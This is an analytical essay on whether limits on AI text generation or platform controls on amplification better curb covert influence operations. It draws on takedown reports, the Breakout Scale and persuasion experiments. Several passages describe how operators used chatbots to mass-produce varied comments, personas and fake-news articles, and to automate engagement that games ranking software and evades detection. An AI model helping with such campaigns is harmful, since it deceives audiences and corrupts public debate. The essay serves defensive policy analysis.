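# Whether limits on AI text generation or controls on amplification better curb influence operations

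## What is an AI-assisted influence operation, and where can it be stopped?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run such operations. Their usual tools are social media accounts for invented people, websites that pose as newspapers, and likes and shares that make a message look more popular than it is. An operation is AI-assisted when its operators use artificial intelligence for part of this work. Most often they use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write, translate and edit text.

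The key element of this definition is concealment. The message may be true or false, and the operator may be foreign or domestic. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a narrower category called "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which covers efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), the company removes such networks because they are deceptive, regardless of what they post. An operation that persuades a real newspaper to publish an essay by an invented expert fits the broader definition even if it uses no fake accounts.

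Open propaganda is one of several activities that resemble influence operations. A state broadcaster that publishes under its own name may mislead, but its audience can find out who is speaking. Twitter drew this line in August 2019, as François recounts in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). It stopped selling advertisements to state-controlled media after Chinese outlets had used them against protesters in Hong Kong, but it let those outlets keep their ordinary accounts. The distinction is less clear when a state hides its ownership of an outlet, as Russia did with the Baltnews network.

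Ordinary campaigning also involves coordination, paid writers and emotional appeals, but the party or charity openly identifies itself as the source. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign* proposes a scale of acceptability based on how open a campaign is about its origins, the quality of its content and what it urges its audience to do. A campaign that pays influencers without disclosing it would fall somewhere in the middle.

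Spammers and fraudsters buy the same fake accounts and use the same chatbots as influence operators, but they want money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence operations as separate categories. Some cases are harder to classify. In 2016, website owners in Veles, in what is now North Macedonia, filled Facebook with partisan American politics to earn advertising revenue, as Jacob Wallis recalls in Smith, Bateman and Jackson's collection *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). Their motive makes them spammers, even though their posts also had a political effect. The distinction matters in practice because a scam has to end in a payment, which banks get a chance to stop, while an influence operation needs only attention.

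### Two kinds of control

A generation limit is a control applied by the AI model or its provider. The model may refuse a request, and the provider may monitor use, ban accounts, or cap how much text one customer can produce. The provider may also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector can pick up later. These controls depend on the operator using a model that someone supervises. If the operator runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers, the developer has no account to ban.

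Amplification controls target the spread of content. Platforms can check accounts at sign-up, remove fake accounts and fake engagement (likes, shares, follows, views or comments from accounts that an operation controls or pays for), limit how often an account posts, or change the software that ranks what people see. Meta tries to remove an operation's whole network at once because operators can replace accounts that are removed one at a time.

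Both kinds of control face displacement: an operator who meets a block on one tool or platform moves to another.

### One campaign, step by step

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, divide online operations into ten phases, from acquiring accounts and other assets to surviving a takedown. They call the sequence a kill chain, a term from the military and computer security. Breaking one link stops part of the operation, and breaking many stops all of it. Not every operator goes through every phase. Six steps are enough to show where the controls apply.

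Suppose a contractor, working secretly for a foreign government, wants voters in a neighboring country to oppose a new military base. The contractor starts by studying the audience, choosing themes and setting quotas. One operation documented by OpenAI required 20 posts a day from each fake account. If the contractor does this planning with a hosted chatbot, the AI company can refuse to help and close the account. ChatGPT refused to help one user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, though the user's later status reports suggested the campaign went ahead without it. The AI company can't see planning done in a spreadsheet or an encrypted chat, and the platforms usually can't either.

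The contractor then asks a model to write comments in the voices of a farmer, a nurse and a retired soldier, and an essay on what the base will cost. At this stage, only the AI company can intervene, by refusing the request, banning the account, capping usage or watermarking the text. If the contractor runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no one can apply these controls.

The contractor then needs accounts, which require email addresses, phone numbers, internet connections and profile pictures. This is the first point where a social media platform can act, and email providers, phone companies and website hosts can act here too. Nimmo and Hutchins give the example of a network that signs up through one obscure email provider and uses computer-generated portraits. A platform that learns to spot this combination can remove the accounts before they post anything.

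Once the contractor has accounts, it starts posting. Some operators post content on their own pages and hope that someone finds it, which Nimmo and Hutchins call "post and pray". Others target an audience by replying to particular people, using a community's hashtags, buying advertisements or writing to journalists. The platform can limit posting, reject the advertisements or take down the network. If the content is on the contractor's own website, only the company that hosts the site can remove it, although platforms can still block links to it.

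The contractor's other accounts then amplify the posts by liking and sharing them, and a vendor may sell several thousand more likes. Platforms can delete this fake engagement or adjust their ranking software to ignore it. Nimmo and Hutchins point out that when fake accounts share a post to their own timelines, it looks popular but reaches no real people. The tactic works only if ranking software or real readers respond to the inflated numbers.

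In the last step, people outside the operation, such as a popular blogger, a newspaper or a member of parliament, repeat the message. Their accounts are real, so a platform's search for fake accounts won't catch them. It is now up to editors, who can check whether an author exists. A contractor can also skip to this step by sending the essay to a newsroom. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) mentions a separate campaign from Iran that used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real outlets then published under fake bylines. The AI company could step in at the writing stage of that campaign, but social media platforms had much less to act on.

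No single defender sees the whole chain. Platforms tend to know the infrastructure behind the accounts on their own services, while outside researchers can more easily follow an operation across several sites. More recently, AI companies have been able to see drafts and sometimes a manager's instructions. Defenders therefore share leads. For example, OpenAI's investigation of a Russian-origin operation aimed at Africa began with a tip from Meta.

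### Length and stage are different distinctions

Long-form content (articles and essays of several hundred words or more) and short-form content (posts, replies and comments of a sentence or two) both pass through the generation and amplification stages, so generation limits and amplification controls are relevant to each. A model can write articles, which take effort to produce, and also the comments that make a post look busy. Articles also need to be distributed to reach readers.

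| | Making the text: generation limits | Spreading the text: amplification controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-form** | A model writes fifty replies in different voices. The AI company can refuse, or ban the user. | Fake accounts post the replies under a news story. The platform can remove the accounts or cap their posting. |
| **Long-form** | A model drafts or translates a 900-word essay. The AI company can refuse, or ban the user. | A fake news page links to the essay, or an invented author pitches it to a newspaper. The platform can remove the page, but only an editor can reject the pitch. |

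Real operations fall into more than one category. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* lists planted articles and mass commenting as separate activities of the same Iranian campaign. Unlike an article, a fake comment is both content, with an argument someone may read, and fake engagement that makes the post it answers look more active. A limit on generating comments therefore also removes some amplification.

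### Actor, behavior, content

Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, proposed in 2019 that investigators analyze deception campaigns by actor, behavior and content. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides it. The behavior is the techniques, automated or manual, that let a few people appear to have the impact of many. The content is the material itself, which may be harmful in its own right, such as false medical advice or doctored video.

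François observed that American public debate focused on actors (who is a Russian troll?), technology companies on behavior, and governments on content. She suspected that governments focused on content because every user can see it. Evidence of actors and behavior is mainly in data that platforms hold, so much of the public evidence on influence operations comes from the companies that removed them, and those companies choose which cases to publish.

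The framework helps to show what each control acts on. When an AI company bans a user, it acts on the actor. A refusal depends on the content of a request, which is often a poor guide because a student and the contractor might ask for the same essay against the same military base. When a platform removes a network of fake accounts, it acts on behavior, and it can do so without deciding whether the posts are true or machine-written.

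Alexandre Alaphilippe of the research group EU DisinfoLab later argued for a fourth letter in Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework*. Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation* explains that the D stands for distribution. François had already warned, under behavior, that operators can trick recommendation software into promoting their campaigns. A separate letter puts more emphasis on the platforms' own role in spreading campaigns, which is the part that ranking changes target.

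### The Breakout Scale

Investigators also need to compare how far operations get. Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale, published with the Brookings Institution in 2020 and restated in the collection by Smith and colleagues, rates them from one to six. The lower categories depend on how many communities see the content and how many platforms it appears on. A community here is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local paper.

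| Category | Test | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost only each other |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 sites, mostly to silence |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
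| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians with large followings repeat it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade papers that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It causes a real-world or policy effect, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an Indian operation had staged |

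Nimmo designed the scale to rate potential impact during an investigation. Content fails if nobody sees it, but views alone don't show that it persuaded anyone. He also advises rating long operations moment by moment. The Chinese network Spamouflage mostly stayed in Category Two, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister reposted it to 1.7 million followers.

The scale is still in regular use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives a Category One rating to a group of accounts that posted about technology and tariffs on one platform, with no breakout. High ratings need more careful interpretation because they can show that content reached the press without showing how many people read it there. OpenAI put an operation in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had carried some of its articles, although its Facebook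 posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but misses those that work through relationships, such as by settling fake personas into a community or talking to people one at a time. AI makes these slower campaigns cheaper, so the scale may miss more operations in the future.

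### Counting changed minds

Exposure is only half of what one would like to know. Researchers have not even settled what "impact" means: EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* leaves open whether to judge it by online reach, real-world outcomes or shifts in attitude. For comparing controls, a simple piece of accounting goes a long way:

minds changed = people reached × average effect per person reached

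"People reached" counts each real person once, excluding fake accounts and repeat views. The effect is the share of those people who end up holding a view they would not otherwise have held. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further and requires changed behavior, but it likewise requires a comparison with what would probably have happened without the operation. If a comment reaches 40,000 people and moves 0.5 percent of them, it changes 200 minds, while an essay that moves 5 percent of its 2,000 readers changes 100.

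Because reach and average effect per person multiply, halving either one halves the result. Displacement reduces that gain. If a platform halves an operation's reach and the operator recovers half of the loss elsewhere, the net reduction is a quarter. Either kind of control can affect both terms. A generation limit can leave an operator with less text to spread and also with worse text. Removing fake likes cuts reach if ranking software was counting them, and it may also weaken the effect if readers trust what looks popular. Widening a campaign's reach can also lower its average effect, since the extra people may care less about the subject.

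Influence operations can do harm without changing anyone's opinion, so a count of people persuaded would leave some harms out. Meta lists brigading, in which groups flood a person with hostile messages or comments, and mass reporting, in which they abuse complaint systems to get someone's posts removed. These tactics can silence a critic without changing her mind, and people who would have read her posts never see what she would have written. Drowning out a subject with irrelevant posts similarly keeps information from readers. Fake accounts can also mislead people about what their neighbors think without changing their own views, and people who believe they are in a minority may keep quiet.

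An operation can even try to benefit from getting caught. In 2018 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, lost about a hundred Instagram accounts shortly before the US midterm elections. It then falsely claimed that it had many more and had already swung the vote. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "perception hacking". The claim met with ridicule, but belief in it would have damaged people's trust in the election without changing their position on any issue.

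## Is writing the content or getting it seen the harder part?

An influence operation needs something to post and a way to get it seen. Language models have made the posts very cheap to write. How much that helps an operator depends on how much of the budget used to go to writing. If writing took a tenth of the budget, free text lets the operator run a campaign about 11 percent larger for the same money. If it took six tenths, the campaign could be two and a half times as large. Which part is harder matters for choosing controls, because restricting something an operator barely needs or can easily replace won't slow the operation much.

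### The case for distribution as the bottleneck

In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on influence operations. Over three months it had banned accounts linked to five of them, including the Chinese network Spamouflage and Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for imitating real news sites. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and was by then the company's principal investigator, told the American broadcaster NPR that the operators had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". AI gave them more output and better translations, he said, but no credible way to get the material in front of an audience. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* reports that some Spamouflage posts drew replies only from other fake accounts in the same network. Few real people responded to the operations, and some of those who did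 called the posts fake.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made the same point in terms of cost a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023). They argued that getting false material into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does nothing to lower the cost of distribution. Their example is a hoax tweet with an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and a digital artist could have made a better one in ten minutes. The tweet spread because a blue check mark made the account look like a news organization, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then retweeted it. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed Twitter for making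 verification cheap and easy to get.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a larger supply of misinformation spreads further only if people want more of it than they can find, or if producers can't make enough. The paper found no evidence of either. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users, distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, reads most of them. Attention is also limited, so new posts mostly compete for the same few minutes.

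They made a similar argument about quality. Most people get nearly all their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Since AI can also help reliable outlets, it would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for the net effect to favor misleading content. Simon and Altay later argued in *Generative AI and elections* that fears about AI's effect on voting are overblown too. The 2023 paper relies mainly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media and acknowledges that it can't rule out larger effects elsewhere.

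The demand argument fits misinformation better than it fits influence operations. Someone who distrusts doctors may seek out a false story about vaccines, but nobody seeks out a fake reply under a neighbor's post. An operator who writes comments is trying to change how a discussion looks to people who came to it for another reason, and this can work even if those people have no desire for false stories. The cost argument still holds, because the fake reply needs an account that people can see.

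Kapoor and Narayanan note that studies of the Russian accounts active around the 2016 American election have found no meaningful effect on attitudes, polarization or voting, which should temper expectations about distribution too.

### The case that cheap text changes who takes part and how

The fullest statement of the opposing view came from researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, who held a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) called their forecast speculative. They listed distribution as one of four things a propagandist needs, along with a capable model, access to it, and an audience that the message affects. They disagree with Nimmo about how much cheap text changes the rest of an influence operation.

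Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to lead more people to attempt influence operations. A medical student at Harvard had used GPT-2, an early and weak model, to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, and submitted them as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. A researcher had also trained a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that political groups could do what these individuals had done. They also expected firms that sell influence to benefit, partly because marketing companies have legitimate uses for language models, so AI providers have little reason to refuse them.

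The bottleneck argument doesn't cover the Idaho case. The student needed no followers, because a government that asks for public comments has to accept them. Email to politicians works similarly. Goldstein and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the machine-written messages slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. A reply doesn't show that a legislator's vote changed. Still, the hard part in channels like these was always writing thousands of letters that didn't look like copies of one another.

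Goldstein and colleagues also expected cheap text to make new tactics affordable. An operator could write a different article for each type of reader, or run chatbots that argue with people one at a time. Each turn of a conversation needs new text, so writing makes up most of the cost, and a human operator can hold only a few conversations at once. Experiments can test whether such conversations persuade anyone.

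Their last argument is that language models can also help operators get their content seen. Between 2014 and 2016, many operations ran networks of automated accounts that posted identical sentences, known as copypasta, and investigators found the networks by searching for the repeated text. Twitter also changed how it calculated trending topics so that bots counted for less. Some well-funded state operators then replaced large bot networks with fewer, carefully built personas. A language model can give every account its own wording, which removes one of the clues investigators used. If the accounts last longer as a result, they reach more people.

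### Fish Food: one prompt, six accounts

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Operation Fish Food, which OpenAI described in February 2026. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. At least some of the users were probably in Russia. They usually prompted in Russian, asking for posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under Rybar's own name. The main user also ordered batches of English comments. OpenAI's investigators found exact matches for many of these comments on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar, but could not establish how the text got there from ChatGPT.

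A single prompt produced seven tweets, and the investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet had more than 150,000 views by X's count and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

One model wrote all six tweets in one go, so differences in writing skill are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the tweets were not randomly assigned to accounts, and each was worded differently. Follower counts explain only part of the gap. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers but got 2,600 times as many views. That is about one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fourteen or fifteen on the smaller account. X's ranking software, reposts by others or purchased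 views could account for the rest. The comparison also can't show how much better or worse writing would have changed any one account's views, because the accounts differed while the writing stayed much the same.

A high view count also doesn't mean many changed minds. The operation's content praised Russia, criticized Ukraine and accused Western countries of foreign interference. Most people who follow an account that posts such things chose to, and many may have already agreed with it. Suppose 100,000 different people saw the popular tweet, 90,000 of them already held its view, and it won over 0.5 percent of the rest. It would have changed 50 minds, the same as a tweet seen by 10,000 undecided people. Believers may add to the total by passing the message on, but OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up the content. It rated the operation at the top end of Category Three.

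The same user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer, including running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, paid publications in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Most of these are ways of getting content seen. Another prompt concerned a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find activity on the ground that matched these pitches, so they may never have led to a sale, but they are evidence of what the seller thought it could charge for.

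### Operations with no large account to post from

Few operators can borrow an account with 600,000 followers. The people behind STORM-2035, a probably Iranian operation, had to rely on accounts that almost nobody followed. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), they prompted ChatGPT in Persian and usually asked for about a dozen tweets at a time. X accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela then posted the tweets, which supported causes such as Scottish independence and Latino rights. The accounts posted nothing else. One that normally wrote in English about Scotland switched to Spanish, apparently by mistake.

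Stop News, a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company, was more ambitious. Its operators used ChatGPT to write articles for fake African and British news sites and scripts for short videos with an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how, for the most elaborate videos, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each piece to use in another company's video model.

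OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations from 2026 that joined arguments Americans were already having. The first, which OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon, probably involved a private technology company working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills, posting comments and comic strips beside links to genuine news stories about power prices. The second, Tech and Tariffs, produced comments and cartoons against American trade policy. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform.

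A Russian campaign that invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and gave it an address in Israel hardly needed a model to fill the institute's website. OpenAI sampled 36 of the articles credited to the institute's experts and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts advertising the site, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Copying was free before language models existed, which is what Simon, Altay and Mercier meant by an already plentiful supply.

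| Operation | Use of AI | Main channels | Reach | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food (Russia) | Batches of comments, posts in three languages, some video | X, Telegram | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | Top end of Category Three |
| STORM-2035 (Iran) | Tweets, about a dozen at a time | X | Typically 150 to 350 views, with no likes, shares or comments | Category One |
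| Stop News (Russia) | Articles, video scripts, translation, prompts for other models | Fake news sites, X, TikTok, YouTube | 172 followers on X, about 1,900 each on TikTok and YouTube | Category Two, revised from Three |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Comments, comic strips, edited images, code | Mainly X | No evidence of meaningful breakout | No separate rating |
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Short comments, cartoons, work reports | X | Little or no visible engagement for most posts | Category One |
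| Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Telegram, X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Lower end of Category Three |

Most of these results support Nimmo. The operators could generate as much fluent text as they liked in several languages, but their posts drew almost no response. Length made some difference, since operators who sent long articles to newsrooms got further than their social media results would suggest. The Iranian operators who placed nearly 100 articles used seven invented journalists, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported.

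Follower count also doesn't explain why some of Stop News's TikTok videos did far better than others. The channel posted 56 videos to the same audience of about 1,900 followers, and the most popular got 63,300 views while the least popular got 87. On YouTube, 50 videos from a channel of about the same size averaged 5,100 views. TikTok's software recommends videos to people who don't follow the account, and Kapoor and Narayanan noted that on such platforms the content matters rather than who made it. An operator there has a reason to produce many videos in the hope that the software promotes one, and AI makes each attempt cheaper. Stop News still gained little. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone reshared the YouTube videos or that the press cited them, and no X post got more than four retweets.

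### Meta's findings in 2026

By August 2026, Meta was reporting that its investigators had identified generative AI use by every network in its latest batch of takedowns. A year earlier, AI-generated content had been an occasional tactic, mostly among the best-funded operators. The uses ranged from a profile photo to automated production of text, images and video. Some operators now built entirely synthetic personas, each with a face, talking videos, a biography and research articles. Networks linked to Russia and Iran made AI video, as did firms for hire.

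If every network used AI, AI use can't be the reason some had a thousand times more followers than others. Meta found the Burke Institute's network after a tip from OpenAI, and the institute's Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts had about 200 followers each. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, had about 184,200 followers on its Pages. Its operators first built that audience with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then slipped political posts into the same people's feeds.

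Advertising spending doesn't explain the difference very well either. The French and Spanish network spent about $21,400, or about 12 cents per Page follower. The Burke Institute network spent $6,400, or at least $16 per follower. An Iranian network of 35 accounts, for which Meta lists no advertising, had 79,400 Instagram followers, and some of its fake American personas ran political meme pages. The per-follower figures aren't true prices, since followers also arrive without advertisements and some may be fake. But the comparison suggests that paying for exposure works much better when the content suits the people who see it. Such content takes local knowledge, which Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to supply.

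An Israeli firm that Meta caught used AI to get its posts seen. Its network had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, many of them automated. The firm's software used a commercial AI service to write comments that fit their context, then posted them under the posts of the network's main accounts. This was meant to make those posts seem widely discussed so that Meta's ranking software would show them to more people. The operators called the method "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, although it spent only about $100 on advertisements.

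The staff behind Data Center Bandwagon had similar plans. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms, and they drafted a work report on how to use Facebook's groups, ads and recommendations without getting caught. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that generative AI does not reduce the cost of distribution now has exceptions.

Meta didn't publish how many of the Israeli network's 248,000 followers were real, so that number may overstate the size of its audience. In March 2026 Meta described an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts with AI-generated portraits and invented careers. It had about 41,000 followers but "negligible engagement" from real communities.

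### How far the takedown record can be trusted

AI companies can describe only the operations that used their products and that they noticed. OpenAI found signs that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead, but only because the user kept bringing status reports to ChatGPT. An operator who used an open-weight model and never brought such reports to ChatGPT would not appear in OpenAI's record. Meta can see accounts whichever model wrote their posts, but only on its own services. The operations missing from both records are probably better hidden, but not necessarily more widely read. Still, Nimmo warned in 2024 that some operations fail for years and then suddenly break out when nobody is watching.

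Platforms are also partly responsible for the small audiences in these reports. Meta removed the Iranian network early and said that its operators had not yet built a real audience. X had suspended Tech and Tariffs accounts before OpenAI published its findings. Meta describes platform defenses as the bottleneck for operations that use AI. Distribution is difficult largely because companies spend money restricting it, and the Pentagon hoax shows what can happen when one of them relaxes a check. The bottleneck argument therefore gives no reason to think that distribution would stay difficult if platforms cut back on these defenses.

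Investigators also have to judge an operation's impact from outside, and their judgments can change. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two. The Burke Institute's apparent reach varies by platform. Meta counted a few hundred followers on its own services, while OpenAI found a dozen Telegram channels, most with 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

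Both companies have an interest in how people read their cases. OpenAI sells the tool that wrote the text, so it benefits if the accounts that post the text seem to matter more. Meta benefits if its methods for catching fake accounts appear to work as well as ever. OpenAI was also a target of the network behind Tech and Tariffs, which spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data, and it has a commercial stake in the data centers that the other Chinese operation attacked. OpenAI's account of the two campaigns describes American AI infrastructure as a foundation of the country's technological leadership. The view and follower counts are harder to distort because they came from public pages. Simon, Altay and Mercier reached the same conclusion about distribution in 2023, as did Kapoor and Narayanan. Neither group was defending a product, but both wrote before operators used these tools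 routinely.

The evidence is also biased toward what outsiders can count. Takedown reports are full of view counts for tweets and videos because those counts are public. Emails, private chats and approaches to individuals have no public counts, and these are the channels where Goldstein and colleagues expected cheap writing to help most. For example, the Data Center Bandwagon operators used ChatGPT to write to a YouTuber while posing as Chinese immigrants in America. They wanted the YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI could see the drafts, but outsiders could not tell from any public page whether the YouTuber believed them.

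## How much does AI-written text change minds, and does length matter?

View counts and follower numbers are evidence of an operation's reach, but evidence of its average effect on each person reached has to come from experiments. Researchers recruit people online, usually for a few dollars, and randomly assign them to read a persuasive text, chat with a persuasive model, or do something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably the text's effect.

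Some experimenters measure the share of people who agree with a statement. Others ask people to rate their view from 0 to 100 and report how far the average moves. Both report results in "points", but a ten-point rise in the share who agree means that ten more people in every hundred agree, while a ten-point move in the average may mean that everyone shifted a little and few switched sides. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

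### Propaganda articles

In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with real propaganda for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles. Then 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with the main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

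Agreement with the claim was 24.4 percent among people who had read nothing on the topic, 43.5 percent among readers of the GPT-3 articles and 47.4 percent among readers of the originals. A little human work closed the gap between GPT-3 and the originals. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim, and leaving them out raised agreement to 45.6 percent. With a better-written prompt and only the best article on each topic, it reached 52.7 percent. That last figure overstates the method's effectiveness, because the researchers identified the best articles from survey results that a propagandist wouldn't have in advance.

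A gain of about 20 points is large for an article people read in a minute or two, and the choice of question probably explains part of it. Few Americans had firm views on Saudi funding for the wall, and participants answered just after reading an article about it. Accepting a factual claim is also easier than changing one's mind about a policy or a candidate.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a real operation that posed as an American news site with invented journalists and switched to AI partway through. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. Until September 20, 2023, its operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, they had GPT-3 rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian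 state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that the article favored Republicans and cast Democrats in a negative light.

The researchers collected nearly every post from April to November 2023, 22,889 in total. After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. The increase would be larger if measured against the two months just before the switch, when the operators had slowed down. The site also covered more subjects, and a statistical measure of topic variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Stories about guns and crime became more common, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators no longer needed sources that already had the right slant, because they could have the model add it to mainstream reports.

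The switch did not measurably change how persuasive the articles were. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets increased readers' agreement with the articles' claims. The older, copied articles did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

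This result compares AI with plagiarism. Professional partisan writers had written the copied articles, so the operators already had competent prose for free. AI gave them volume, variety and wording that a search engine couldn't match to an earlier article. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. The articles also seem to have been mostly filler, there to make the site look like a working newspaper when it ran one of its dozen or so invented stories. The most successful one, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. A dozen stories are few enough to write by hand, so losing access to GPT-3 would have hurt the filler more than the yacht story.

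### Messages against conversations

Unlike an article, a chatbot can adapt to each reader and answer objections. The largest test of this difference is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

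Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants talk with an AI model and others read a 200-word message written by the same model. A message from GPT-4o moved the average view by 6.1 points out of 100, and a conversation moved it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Conversations therefore moved views about 50 percent more than messages did. One month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

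Not every study has found that conversations persuade more than single messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial American issues in which neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Single messages can also move views by more than 6 or 7 points. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), one AI-written message moved views on policy by 9.74 points on average, about as much as a whole conversation in the British study. If conversations work mainly because they carry more material, as later experiments suggest, a conversation that adds little new material should have little advantage over a good essay.

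Views about candidates are harder to move than views about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters exchange three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for a candidate, before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris on policy moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Roughly a third of the American effect remained about six weeks later. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a great deal about both candidates. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, strong opponents moved nearly 15 points.

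### Is it the length, the facts or the back-and-forth?

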